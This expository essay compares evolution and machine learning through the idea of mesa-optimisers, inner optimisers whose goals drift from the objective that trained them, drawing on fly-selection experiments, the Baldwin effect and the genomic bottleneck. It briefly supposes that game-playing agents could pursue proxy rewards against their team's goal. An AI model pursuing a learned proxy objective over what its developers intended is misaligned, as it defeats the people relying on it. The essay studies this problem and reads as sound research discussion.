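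"Risks from Learned Optimization" also defines a behavioural objective, the one an ideal observer would infer from everything a system does. Unlike a mesa-objective, it doesn't have to be at work inside the system, so any object has one, though a bottle cap's may be no more than "behave like a bottle cap". A biologist who describes a cactus's spines as a strategy against herbivores is describing a behavioural objective.

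Evolution's base objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive fitness. Hubinger and colleagues do not count plants as mesa-optimisers, because plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. They count humans because human brains also run goal-directed searches, which let people do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. People's goals differ from fitness, and choosing to have no children may be a sign of this.

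The two objectives differ for practical reasons. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain doesn't need to make that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies such as food, mating and community as work that evolution has done in advance. Early humans also could not discover DNA through their senses, so they would have needed an inborn model of genetics to care about their genes. An inborn liking for food takes much less genetic information, because people can see and taste food.

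In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Evolution does prove that systems that search and plan can arise without a designer. It is weaker evidence that one optimiser can produce another with a different objective, because natural selection does not meet their definition of an optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues used "mesa-optimiser" in place of an older term, "optimization daemon", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had used. The older term came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They thought its anthropomorphic connotations could mislead, since "daemon" suggests a creature with a will of its own rather than a kind of algorithm.

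### A slow signal around a fast one

The writer Gwern Branwen describes the same picture more generally in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essay that compares selection to running a business with no feedback except bankruptcy. Branwen thinks the slow outer signal cannot be cheated, while the fast inner learner relies on a measure that can be wrong.

In machine learning, the credit-assignment problem is the difficulty of finding out which decisions led to a result. Branwen compares several ways of dealing with it.

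The crudest method is evolutionary. Thousands of slightly different networks each play a whole video game, and the program builds the next network from them according to their final scores, without identifying which moves helped.

Branwen illustrates a second method with an example from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who trained a network to play Pong, an early video game based on table tennis. Suppose the network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12 games. The training program then makes all 2,400 decisions from the winning games more likely and all 17,600 from the losing games less likely. Many of these corrections are wrong. If the network returns the ball well at decision 50 but misses it at decision 150, the program makes both the good return and the miss less likely. But good returns make winning slightly more likely, so the errors average out over enough games.

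The average emerges slowly. When a player wins 12 per cent of its games, each result carries about 0.53 bits of information, or less than 0.003 bits per decision. Karpathy's network played roughly 200,000 games before it was slightly better than the game's built-in player. Even so, methods of this type need three to ten times fewer games than the evolutionary method.

A learner can do much better if it has a model of its surroundings and can use the model to trace a result back to the actions that caused it. One such program, PILCO, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as ten attempts, while methods like Karpathy's can struggle to do so in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it cannot handle tasks much harder than the pole.

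The closest artificial parallel Branwen gives to evolution and brains is a team of programs that researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained to play capture-the-flag in the video game *Quake*. During each match, the programs learned from frequent points for events such as capturing flags, but a program could collect many points while its team lost. The researchers therefore added a slower process that selected for wins. After each set of matches, they replaced the weaker of 30 programs with altered copies of the stronger ones. The copies could differ in how much reward they got from each event, so selection shaped which events the programs were rewarded for most. Without this selection, Branwen expects the programs might have learned to put their own points ahead of the team's win, or to chase early gains that led to defeat.

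In biology, the claim that the outer signal cannot be cheated is true only in a limited sense. A gene spreads only by leaving more copies of itself, so its success cannot be faked. But a gene that gets into more than half of an animal's sperm can spread while reducing the animal's number of offspring. The signal therefore reliably tracks which genes leave more copies, but those genes may not be good for the animal or even for its fitness.

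### Pain

Branwen uses the same idea to explain why pain hurts. An animal could in principle receive a neutral warning that its hand is burning and plan accordingly. Pain instead adds a penalty to the plan that the planner cannot simply dismiss. Branwen suggests this is useful because brains plan badly. If an animal's plans keep damaging its body, pain will eventually outweigh whatever mistaken belief led to them.

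In this account, pain motivates us through its painfulness rather than its sensation. Either can occur without the other. Some patients who receive morphine after pain has begun report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it, and lobotomised patients have said the same. Conversely, one man could not feel heat normally on one side of his body after a stroke. When researchers applied strong heat to a spot on his arm, he became agitated and described a "clearly unpleasant" feeling, but he denied that it was pain or burning.

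Attempts to replace pain with warnings support Branwen's argument. The physician Paul Brand spent years trying to develop gloves and socks that would measure heat and pressure for people who could no longer feel injuries, such as patients with leprosy. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's team added electric shocks, he saw patients switch the system off, do the dangerous thing and switch it on again.

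One can also imagine a mind that feels pleasure whenever it follows its best plan, and so would enjoy running across burning sand to reach water. Branwen asks what would happen if the plan were wrong and there were no water. Such a mind might keep enjoying the run until it died.

These cases give good reason to think that animals need a penalty they cannot switch off, but they do not show how pain evolved. Pain is also less reliable than the comparison with an outer signal suggests, since chronic pain can continue when it serves no purpose. It seems better to call pain another proxy, with an unusually strong influence on behaviour. On this view, when a person plans while in pain, an evolved signal keeps interrupting a separate planning process, so the person is not one optimiser with a single objective.

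### Organisms as adaptation-executers

The second view starts from such evolved mechanisms. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued against colleagues who treated animals and people as if they strove for fitness. One of them, Robin Dunbar, suggested in 1988 that the variety of social behaviour within a species follows from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Researchers who take this approach explain a behaviour by showing how it increases fitness now.

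Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, objected that this gets the causes wrong. An animal's genes are in place from conception and are there because of how its ancestors fared. Its behaviour depends on the mechanisms those genes help build and on what it encounters. If the behaviour still increases fitness, that is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to those mechanisms.

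They later condensed the argument into a phrase that *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes, that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers". They wrote that selection cannot directly "see" an individual in a specific situation. Differences in reproduction over many generations determine which mechanisms wolves have. When a wolf comes to a frozen river, that process does not adjust the wolf's behaviour to improve its fitness given the state of the ice.

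Tooby and Cosmides illustrate this with children in Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from early childhood and later showed little sexual interest in one another. Among our ancestors, children raised this closely together were often siblings, and inbreeding is harmful. The proposed explanation is a mechanism that uses closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship and dampens attraction. In the kibbutzim this sign was misleading, so people avoided suitable partners.

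A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for some advantage in avoiding childhood companions, perhaps that strangers are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides complain that one can always find such an advantage by adding enough circumstances to the story. In their view, whether the avoidance increases fitness today is irrelevant to why it happens.

Tooby and Cosmides trace the mistake to a confusion between two levels. Evolution involves feedback, because designs that reproduce better become more common. Brains also involve feedback, so people are tempted to treat evolution's supposed goal as the animal's. Tooby and Cosmides still accept that "some psychological structures do contain goal-seeking subsystems", which adjust behaviour until the world matches a state represented inside the animal.

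This concession brings Tooby and Cosmides close to Hubinger and colleagues, who also deny that the goals inside a brain are evolution's. They still differ on how freely the brain pursues its goals. For Hubinger and colleagues, a planning brain can find a good response to a completely new situation. Tooby and Cosmides argue that even planning depends on evolved ways of sorting new situations into old kinds, and they think emotions do much of this sorting. When a person meets a new danger, for example, fear prepares them for it as a danger of a familiar type.

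Yudkowsky brought the phrase "adaptation-executers" into discussions of AI. He compared the taste for sugar and fat to a screwdriver. A screwdriver's designer has a purpose in mind, but the screwdriver doesn't contain that purpose and won't change shape to fit a different screw. The evolutionary history that explains the taste for sugar is likewise not a goal in the tongue or brain, so the taste continues where sugar is cheap and too much of it does harm. The comparison is imperfect because evolution, unlike the designer, has no purpose in mind.

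One can object that a chess program also only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win. Executing adaptations would then be *how* animals maximise fitness, not an alternative to it. On this reply, an animal maximises its *expected* fitness, and sometimes fails to maximise its actual fitness because its expectations suit a past environment.

The objection is right that both descriptions can be true. But a chess program contains a calculation that scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and its moves change when the scores do. The people in the kibbutz knew that their companions were not their siblings. If their brains had been calculating expected fitness from everything they knew, this knowledge should have changed their feelings. One could reply that an unconscious part of the brain "expected" the companions to be siblings, but if every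 failure counts as a mistaken expectation, the theory can't predict behaviour, because it is compatible with anything people do.

### Selection and control

How much the two views disagree depends on what counts as an optimiser. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responded to Hubinger and colleagues by dividing the concept into selection and control. A selection process tries out options, evaluates each one and keeps the best. For example, a car's route planner can consider a hundred routes before the driver sets off, and the bad ones use only computing time.

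A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it cannot fly a hundred paths and keep the best. Each turn also affects which turns it can make later. To judge how well the missile did, we have to compare its path with others it did not take, and it is not obvious which ones to include.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser covers selection but not control, and Demski doubts that this is the right choice. A guided missile may track its target in a simple model of the world and calculate its course from a formula. It has something like a represented objective, but it isn't an optimiser by their definition because it doesn't search. Demski suspects that systems start to resemble agents somewhat before they start to search.

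The two processes can also contain each other. A chess program playing a match is a controller, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over thousands of imagined ones. We can therefore judge it by how well its choice scores in its own model of the game or by how well it does against a real opponent. The same is true of a wolf that plans a hunt. It may choose the best option according to its picture of the forest and still fail because the picture is wrong.

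One of Hubinger's co-authors defended the narrower definition in the discussion below Demski's essay, arguing that a system that searches should still pick options that score well on its objective in unfamiliar conditions, while a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and admitted that a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, since behaviour causes the damage, but none of the co-authors had found one.

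A later forum post, *Optimisation*, makes a similar distinction between prediction and selection. A hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work, whereas bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the non-resistant ones die. According to the post, something that predicts can keep pursuing its goal in new conditions to the extent that its model of the world is accurate, while something shaped by selection usually copes badly outside the conditions that shaped it. The post also allows for mixtures, such as people who evolved to be good at lying, whose lies may involve both a prediction about the listener and an unplanned facial expression.

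Natural selection fits awkwardly even into Demski's category of selection processes. A commenter found that, of the features Demski had listed, natural selection clearly has only one, direct feedback on each option. It cannot test arbitrary options, since new variants differ only slightly from existing ones. How well a variant does depends on which others have already spread. The earlier steps are also not just preparation for a final result, because every generation has to survive. Demski had noticed part of this problem, and ended by wondering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

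If optimisers include controllers, much of the disagreement disappears, because a mammal that shivers when it is cold is both executing an adaptation and controlling its temperature. If optimisers have to search, the question is how much of an animal's behaviour comes from comparing options. Researchers can investigate this by changing the animal's circumstances. An animal that compares options should find new ways of getting what it wants, while one that runs a fixed routine should repeat it even when it no longer works.

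### Four test cases

| System | Objective represented inside? | Search among options? | Optimiser in the narrow sense? | Selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, a target temperature | No | No | Control |
| Plant | None known | No | No | Control |
| Antibody system | Doubtful | Yes, among living cells | Doubtful | Mainly selection |
| Planning human | Yes | Yes, among imagined actions | Yes | Control, with selection inside |

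A thermostat has a clearer objective than most animals do, but it does not compare ways of reaching it. The owner wants a warm room, but the thermostat controls only the temperature its sensor measures, so holding a match under the sensor turns off the heating even if the room is freezing.

Demski describes plants as "very complex thermostats". They respond to light, water and injury in elaborate ways, but no part of a plant seems to hold a target. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), the philosopher David Spurrett points out that the boundary is not sharp, since a Venus flytrap's closing is fairly plainly behaviour, while other plant responses are forms of growth. He cites an experiment in which plants in a Y-shaped maze grew according to a neutral cue that had come to predict light. A larger repeat in 2020 found no evidence of such learning. Even if plants can learn, this would not make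 them optimisers in the narrow sense, because they would also have to compare possible directions of growth before growing.

The antibody system is the hardest case because it carries out something very like natural selection inside one body. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies, which are proteins that stick to germs. Each developing B cell shuffles the pieces of its antibody genes partly at random, so the body has an enormous variety of antibodies before it meets any particular germ. During an infection, the few B cells whose antibodies happen to stick to the germ multiply. Their antibody genes mutate unusually fast, and the cells that bind the germ best are the most likely to survive and multiply again. Within weeks, the body makes antibodies that bind the germ much more tightly. Some of the cells remain for years, but the animal's offspring do not inherit their mutations,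 because these do not get into eggs or sperm.

This process meets Lewontin's three conditions, with cells in place of organisms. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) count it as learning because the body comes to recognise substances that neither it nor its ancestors had met. They think it rivals simple brains in complexity and ability to learn, although it is slower.

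It is less clear that the antibody system has an objective. B cells that bind well outcompete those that bind badly, but no part of the system needs to calculate a score and consult it. Natural selection works the same way, which is why it fails the narrow definition. However, the body keeps fragments of the germ and tests B cells against them, so the fragments arguably serve as a target. Either way, tight binding is only a proxy for health. In people with hay fever, antibodies bind harmless pollen and cause illness.

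If selection can run inside the immune system, it might also run inside the brain. Gerald Edelman, a leading antibody researcher, proposed such a theory, called "neural Darwinism", but few neuroscientists adopted it. In a newer version, groups of nerve cells copy their patterns of activity to one another with some variation, and patterns that solve the problem better spread further. Hamidi and Deacon find this plausible but still hypothetical in real brains. If these mechanisms exist, the brain solves problems more like evolution does than like a planner comparing options on a list.

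A person choosing a path down a mountain passes every version of the test, because they imagine several paths, judge them by safety and effort, and pick one. But evolved routines contribute to the judgement, for example through fear at the edge of a cliff, and the same person sweats and blinks without considering alternatives. Calling humans inner optimisers is therefore shorthand for saying that *some* of what they do results from search.

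### Preferences without a final goal

Spurrett offers a position between the two views. He counts an animal as having preferences if it has internal states that represent the expected value of various outcomes or actions, and if it uses these states to choose. Economists often infer preferences from choices alone, but Spurrett requires the animal to rank its options internally. These preferences need not be conscious, and he thinks many animals have them, including some insects.

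Representations of value are useful because actions have different kinds of costs and benefits. A thirsty animal near a watering hole may also be hungry and may have seen a predator by the water. To choose well, it has to weigh thirst, hunger and danger against one another. Spurrett argues that representing the values of its possible actions can be an efficient way to do this. The animal's overall goal, whether we call it survival or reproduction, need not be represented in its brain.

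Spurrett says that no real organism meets the ideal of having consistent preferences about everything it could do. An animal might have detailed preferences about food, yet switch between looking for food and doing something else without using preferences at all. The signals that feed into its preferences can also mislead it, as when a calorie-free sweetener sets off sugar receptors.

This allows us to ask about particular behaviours instead of whole animals. A wolf might act as an inner optimiser when it hunts, by comparing the expected value of different prey, but follow a fixed routine when it curls up to sleep. Preferences alone are not quite enough for the narrow definition, since an animal could assign a value to whatever is in front of it without searching for alternatives. In his theoretical argument, Spurrett assumes that some animals represent values and explains why that would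 help them, so the evidence that they do has to come from studies of brains and behaviour.

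## The dispute over when selection produces learners

Most living things survive without a brain. A cactus relies on fixed responses, which spare it the mistakes a learner makes and the energy a learner spends on its brain. Selection should therefore favour learning only under certain conditions, and researchers disagree about which. Most behavioural ecologists think the answer depends on how an animal's surroundings change. Some neuroscientists and alignment researchers instead emphasise the size of the genome, which they think is too small to hold everything an animal needs to know.

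### Change between lives, regularity within them

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens argued that selection favours learning when conditions differ between generations but stay predictable within a life. He thought it too vague to say that learning helps in a changing world, because the timing of the change matters. Selection can build in the right response if conditions never change, and if they change from moment to moment, what an animal learned yesterday is useless today.

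In an invented example, an insect feeds ten times in its life and chooses each time between two kinds of plant, A and B. Only one kind has food at any moment, and a meal is worth one unit. A fixed insect always goes to A. A learner picks its first plant at random and then goes to whichever kind had food last time. Its larger brain uses up one unit over its life.

| Where the food is | Fixed insect | Learner |
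|---|---|---|
| Always in A | 10 | 8.5 |
| In A for half of the generations, in B for the other half | 5 on average | 8.5 |
| In A or B at random on each visit | 5 | 4 |

The learner's 8.5 units are half a unit from its first guess plus nine from later visits, minus the one unit its brain uses. Its advantage is larger than the middle row shows if all the insects in a generation face the same conditions, because the fixed type then starves the first time the food is in B, even though it averages 5 units.

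Let *p* be the share of visits, over many generations, on which A has the food, and let *r* be the chance that the food is still in the same kind of plant on the next visit. The fixed insect gets 10*p* and the learner gets 9*r* − 0.5. Apart from the losses from learning, the learner does better if *r* is greater than *p*, that is, if its own experience is a better guide than its ancestors'.

Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to when learning evolves. They add that the idea is hard to test by comparing species, because researchers often cannot check their assumptions about past environments. The definition of "change" also varies between models.

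### Selecting flies for learning

Experimenters can avoid the first problem by controlling the environment. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki did this with fruit flies in an experiment published in 2002, under conditions much like those in the middle row of the table. In each generation, 150 flies from each population could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the jellies contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. For the next six hours, neither did. The researchers bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had never contained quinine.

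The bitter jelly alternated between pineapple and orange each generation, so an inborn preference for either fruit helped only half the time. Eight populations lived under these conditions, and eight control populations never encountered quinine.

At the start, the flies showed no sign of learning in this test. From about generation 15, the selected populations clearly avoided the jelly that had been bitter. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23 this gave the selected flies a 15 per cent fitness advantage over the controls. The selected flies' inborn preferences had not changed.

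The selected flies learned faster and remembered for longer. They changed where they laid their eggs after a single 45-minute lesson, while control flies needed 135 minutes to learn to avoid pineapple and 225 to learn to avoid orange. After 315 minutes, both groups had learned equally well. In a separate test, control flies forgot what they had learned within two hours, but selected flies still remembered it after three. The improvement carried over to apple and tomato jelly, which were new to both groups.

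Stephens' argument predicts this result. However, the control flies could also learn if the lessons were long enough, so selection improved an ability that flies already had. The experiment does not show how the first learners evolved.

### What learning costs

If better learning evolves within 15 generations, it is puzzling that wild flies do not already learn this well. Kawecki's *Evolutionary ecology of learning* suggests that one reason may be a trade-off between learning and other things flies need.

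Mery and Kawecki looked for such a disadvantage in larvae. At generation 37 they put ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and counted the survivors. Larvae from selected and control populations competed equally well when given 125 milligrams of yeast, but those from the selected populations did significantly worse when given 50 or 25 milligrams. This disadvantage appeared before the larvae had learned anything. Crosses between the selected populations did no better, which rules out inbreeding as the cause.

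Using the ability also reduced egg-laying. When Mery and Kawecki gave flies repeated lessons over 24 days, the selected populations laid fewer eggs than without them, but the lessons didn't change how many eggs the controls laid. Among the selected populations, those that kept learning well tended to have the largest drop. The researchers favoured the explanation that storing and replacing memories uses energy that would otherwise go into eggs.

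Other experiments found that selecting flies for a different trait can reduce their learning ability. *Learning Ability and Longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) reported that flies selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, and that flies selected for learning lived shorter lives. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), flies that had adapted to poor food also learned less well. In the same experiment, selection for learning had no detectable effect, so the rapid response that Mery and Kawecki saw is not guaranteed.

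The drawbacks of better learning are not always so clear. Researchers trained females of *Nasonia vitripennis*, the wasp from the sex-ratio experiments, to associate a colour with fly pupae, in which they lay their eggs. They bred only from females that chose the right colour a day later. According to *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, the selected lines learned significantly better within ten generations. *What are the costs of learning?* looked for trade-offs and found only modest ones.

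Stephens' argument depends on how much the ability to learn takes off an animal's score. If the learner's brain in the table took off four units instead of one, the learner would score 5.5 in the middle row, barely ahead of the fixed insect's 5. To judge whether learning benefits an animal when the world changes between generations, we therefore also need to know the size of that deduction for the animal.

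### Changing how reliable experience is

Mery and Kawecki used only one kind of changing environment. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) separately varied how often the same choice was right across generations and how reliably a fly's experience indicated the right choice, which correspond to *p* and *r* in the argument. Their model predicts that learning will evolve when experience is a better guide than an inborn preference, and that an inborn preference will evolve otherwise. The fly populations changed broadly as predicted.

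In a second experiment, published in 2014, Dunlap and Stephens paired quinine with a colour or with a smell and made one pairing more reliable than the other. After 40 generations, flies had become better at learning from the reliable kind of cue. For example, they learned more readily about smells and less readily about colours where smell had been reliable and colour had not. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know at birth, cites this as support for the idea that a species' history of reliable associations shapes what it learns easily.

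These experiments are the most direct tests of Stephens' argument, because the researchers changed the reliability of experience and kept the rest of the flies' environment the same. They also suggest that "learner or fixed response" is too simple a choice, since evolution can make an animal quick to learn one kind of thing and slow to learn another. Follow-up work has become harder because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it had to shut down during the pandemic, according to its website, Cognition on the Wing.

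### The Baldwin effect

Stephens' argument implies that a constant world favours fixed responses, but learning may help a population evolve them. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists independently proposed that learning can guide evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that learn a useful behaviour survive, which gives selection time to favour those that need to learn less of it. This is now called the Baldwin effect.

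Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan made the idea precise in a simulation, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism has a network with 20 connections, and each connection has one right setting. A network with all 20 right is very useful, but one with 19 right is no better than one with none. Each of the genome's 20 positions makes one connection right, wrong or learnable. At the start, about a quarter of the connections are right, a quarter are wrong and half are learnable.

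The population has 1,000 organisms. Each gets 1,000 trials, and on every trial it guesses all of its learnable settings at random. If it finds the right combination, it stops. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to:

fitness = 1 + 19*n*/1000

Here *n* is the number of trials the organism has left when it succeeds. An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with the right settings has a fitness of about 20. Offspring inherit each position from one of two parents. A learnable position stays learnable in the offspring, whatever setting the parent guessed.

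Without learning, this problem is almost impossible to solve. A random genome has one chance in 1,048,576 of being right, and a nearly right genome has no advantage. Even if an organism had the right combination, mating would break it up. With learning, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong positions, and each of these has roughly one chance in six of guessing the positions left to learning. The first success therefore usually comes within a few generations.

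Learning also gives selection something to work on. If an organism has no wrong positions, its average fitness depends on how many it still has to learn:

| Learnable positions | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 20.0 |

Each setting an organism doesn't have to guess makes it succeed sooner, so fitness now rises gradually toward the solution. Over 50 generations, wrong settings almost disappeared and right ones became common.

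But many positions stayed learnable. Hinton and Nowlan themselves gave one reason, which the table shows. Going from ten learnable positions to five more than doubles an organism's fitness, but going from five to none adds only 3 per cent. In 1993 Inman Harvey argued that chance played a larger role. The whole population soon descends from a few early successes, so if these all happened to have the same position learnable, no correct fixed version of it was left to spread, and the simulation had no mutation to bring one back.

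The simulation proves that learning can speed up evolution under favourable assumptions. Nearly right networks are useless, which makes a search without learning as hard as possible. Organisms can also learn from the start, with no drawback except the time it takes, so the simulation cannot explain why learning evolved. Later models with more ordinary relationships between traits and fitness, such as Lauren Ancel's in 2000, suggest that learning speeds up evolution only under narrow conditions.

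### Learning in a constant world

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, looked for the effect in flies. They used the same jellies, but the right one for laying eggs stayed the same for 47 generations, orange for some populations and pineapple for others. Half of each group could first learn from quinine in the wrong jelly, while the other half had only their inborn preference.

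The populations that received lessons evolved to learn better, even though the right choice never changed. The effect was clear by generation 23 in populations where pineapple was the right choice, but appeared only by generation 46 where orange was. A constant environment can therefore favour learning, at least while a population lacks a strong inborn preference for the right choice.

Lessons had opposite effects on the flies' inborn preferences, depending on which fruit was right. The original flies slightly preferred orange, laying 58 per cent of their eggs on it. When pineapple was right, populations with lessons evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than populations without. When orange was right, populations with lessons evolved a weaker inborn preference for it, although this difference was significant only at generation 23.

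Mery and Kawecki attribute this to differences in how much a lesson changes each fly. A fly that already dislikes the wrong jelly has little left to learn, so lessons make flies with slightly different inborn preferences behave more alike, which leaves selection less variation to act on. When most flies like the wrong jelly, those that strongly prefer it hardly change while the undecided ones change a lot, so lessons widen the differences in behaviour and selection acts faster. The Baldwin effect seems to be real in flies, but whether learning speeds up or slows down evolution depends on the population's initial preferences. The later measurements are less certain because an insecticide accident killed 14 of the 39 populations at generation 27.

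### Networks that start badly and learn fast

People also use "Baldwin effect" for the evolution of faster learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026) simulated this with neural networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, a program briefly trains every network on a task, then scores it. The next generation consists of slightly altered copies of the best networks as they were before training, so it doesn't inherit what those networks learned.

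The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training and ordinary simulated evolution both produced networks that balanced it for all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, networks balanced it for 5.3 steps before any training, compared with 6.9 for networks that had been neither evolved nor trained, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the networks from the combined method pushed the cart left and right in a consistent pattern, which overlapped with that of the successful networks more than expected by chance.

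The second task was to learn facts, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Across 4,000 generations, the networks' untrained performance stayed level or got worse, but the average number of passes through the data they needed to master the task fell from 1,597 to 148. Midler and Vazquez conclude that evolution may help explain how brains learn from so few examples.

The journal *eLife*, which published the study with its reviews, called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a comparison without selection, in which the program repeatedly trains a network a little and adds random changes, to find out how much selection contributes. The other considered the method a rediscovery of an existing one and noted that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms already inherited only their starting point, not what they learned.

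The networks also evolved on the same task that they later had to learn, so the study does not show that they became better learners in general. One reviewer suggested that it would be more realistic to evolve them on many tasks and then give them a specific one to learn. The unchanging task also did not produce networks that could do it from the start, which is surprising on Stephens' view. This is probably because the program ignored performance before the end of training, so networks that were competent from birth had no selective advantage.

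Real young animals can die while they are still learning. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* proposes a model in which every failure carries a chance of death. A young animal's chance of reaching adulthood is then the product of its chances of surviving each danger it meets, so selection rewards good performance throughout childhood instead of only at the end.

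Suppose an animal with an inborn response survives each danger 99 per cent of the time, while a learner survives its first danger 80 per cent of the time and each later one 99.9 per cent of the time. If childhood contains ten dangers, 90 per cent of animals with the inborn response grow up but only 79 per cent of learners do, even though the learners end up more skilled. Learners are more likely to grow up only if there are 25 dangers or more. In Grimmer's model, selection can favour either innate knowledge or learning, depending on the dangers. This seems a better way to study the question than a simulation that counts only the final result.

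### The genomic bottleneck

*A critique of pure learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, makes a different argument for learning, based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the genome holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has roughly 100 billion nerve cells with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 100 trillion in all. Identifying one cell among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would take about 3,700 trillion bits, roughly 600,000 times as many as the genome holds.

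The human genome therefore cannot contain a complete wiring list for the brain, though the genomes of some other animals could contain one for theirs. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 nerve cells and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections would take about 60,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits.

Learning need not supply the rest, because a short rule can produce a large pattern. A genome could encode a rule such as "connect each cell of this type to its nearest neighbours" and leave many details to chance. Zador himself thinks that much animal behaviour is innate, and the bottleneck leads him to expect that genomes encode general rules for wiring. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues used small networks to generate the connections of much larger ones, and found that the large networks could perform well on some tasks before any training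 of their own. We can infer from the numbers that the genome has to compress its instructions, but not how much of what it leaves out an animal has to learn.

### Varied tasks and compact solutions

Hubinger and colleagues ask the narrower question of when training will produce an inner optimiser, a system that itself searches among options. A fly that learns to avoid pineapple may not have compared any options, so the fly experiments are only indirect evidence about inner optimisers.

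Their first condition is that the tasks vary. Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so a player does not need to search. Chess has far too many positions for a prepared answer to each. To model the difference, they suppose that there are *N* tasks, each of which needs different behaviour. The outer optimiser has *P* bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. It can spend them on tuning behaviour for each task, or on building a system that does *x* bits of search by itself whenever it meets a task. Building such a system costs *f*(*x*) bits. The optimisation that each task receives is:

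(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

It pays to build in more search until one further bit of it would cost *N* bits. Suppose that *P* is 10,000 and that *f*(*x*) is *x*²:

| Tasks | Bits of tuning per task | Bits of inner search | Total | Total without inner search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With few tasks, inner search adds almost nothing. Its share of the work rises from 40 per cent with 100 tasks to 100 per cent with 200, because the system can direct its whole effort at the task it faces, while the outer optimiser has to divide its tuning among all the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and use the same reasoning to explain why plants' responses have to be simple.

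This condition resembles Stephens' requirement that the right response differ between generations, but the model has no counterpart to *r*. It assumes that a system can tell which task it faces and that its search will then help, whereas Dunlap and Stephens' work suggests that flies evolve to learn less readily from unreliable cues. Variety alone is therefore not enough to favour learning. In the bottom row of the insect table, the learner loses even though the world is as varied as it can be.

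Hubinger and colleagues' second condition is pressure for compact solutions, which can favour search because instructions for finding good moves can be much shorter than a list of them. They think the genome adds to this pressure, since evolution selects DNA and shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas ordinary training adjusts each connection of a network directly. This is a reasonable use of the bottleneck, but the argument has the same gap as before, because a compact solution may be a repeated wiring rule rather than a search.

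A penalty on computing time should work against inner search and favour ready-made rules, much as the drawbacks of learning favour fixed responses in flies. An inner optimiser also has to be reachable by small steps that each improve performance. Hinton and Nowlan showed how learning can create such steps towards a fixed solution, but nobody has shown a comparable path from a fly's simple associations to the ability to compare plans.

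### A test with one maze

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for a world that never changes. Suppose that simulated animals have to get through the same long maze in every generation. By Stephens' argument, selection should eventually favour a fixed route, since nothing remains to be learned. Hubinger and colleagues use almost the same example to argue that selection may favour a general method for solving mazes, even though there is only one maze, if the pressure for short instructions is strong enough. The general method takes less space than a list of every turn.

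Researchers could evolve populations with large and small genomes, some in a single maze and some in mazes that change between generations, and then test them all in a new maze. If animals with small genomes could solve it after evolving in a single maze, pressure for compactness would be enough to produce a general solver. If only animals from changing mazes could solve it, variety would be necessary. The researchers would also have to examine the successful animals' networks to see whether they compare routes, because an animal that always follows the left-hand wall can get out of many mazes without doing so.

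## The dispute over what the brain's learning optimises

A learner needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. A glucose-averse cockroach learns to avoid the smell of vanilla because the sugar that came with it tasted bitter. If it also had to learn that bitterness is bad, it would need another standard to learn that from, and so on. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, use this regress to argue that at least one of an animal's standards must be innate.

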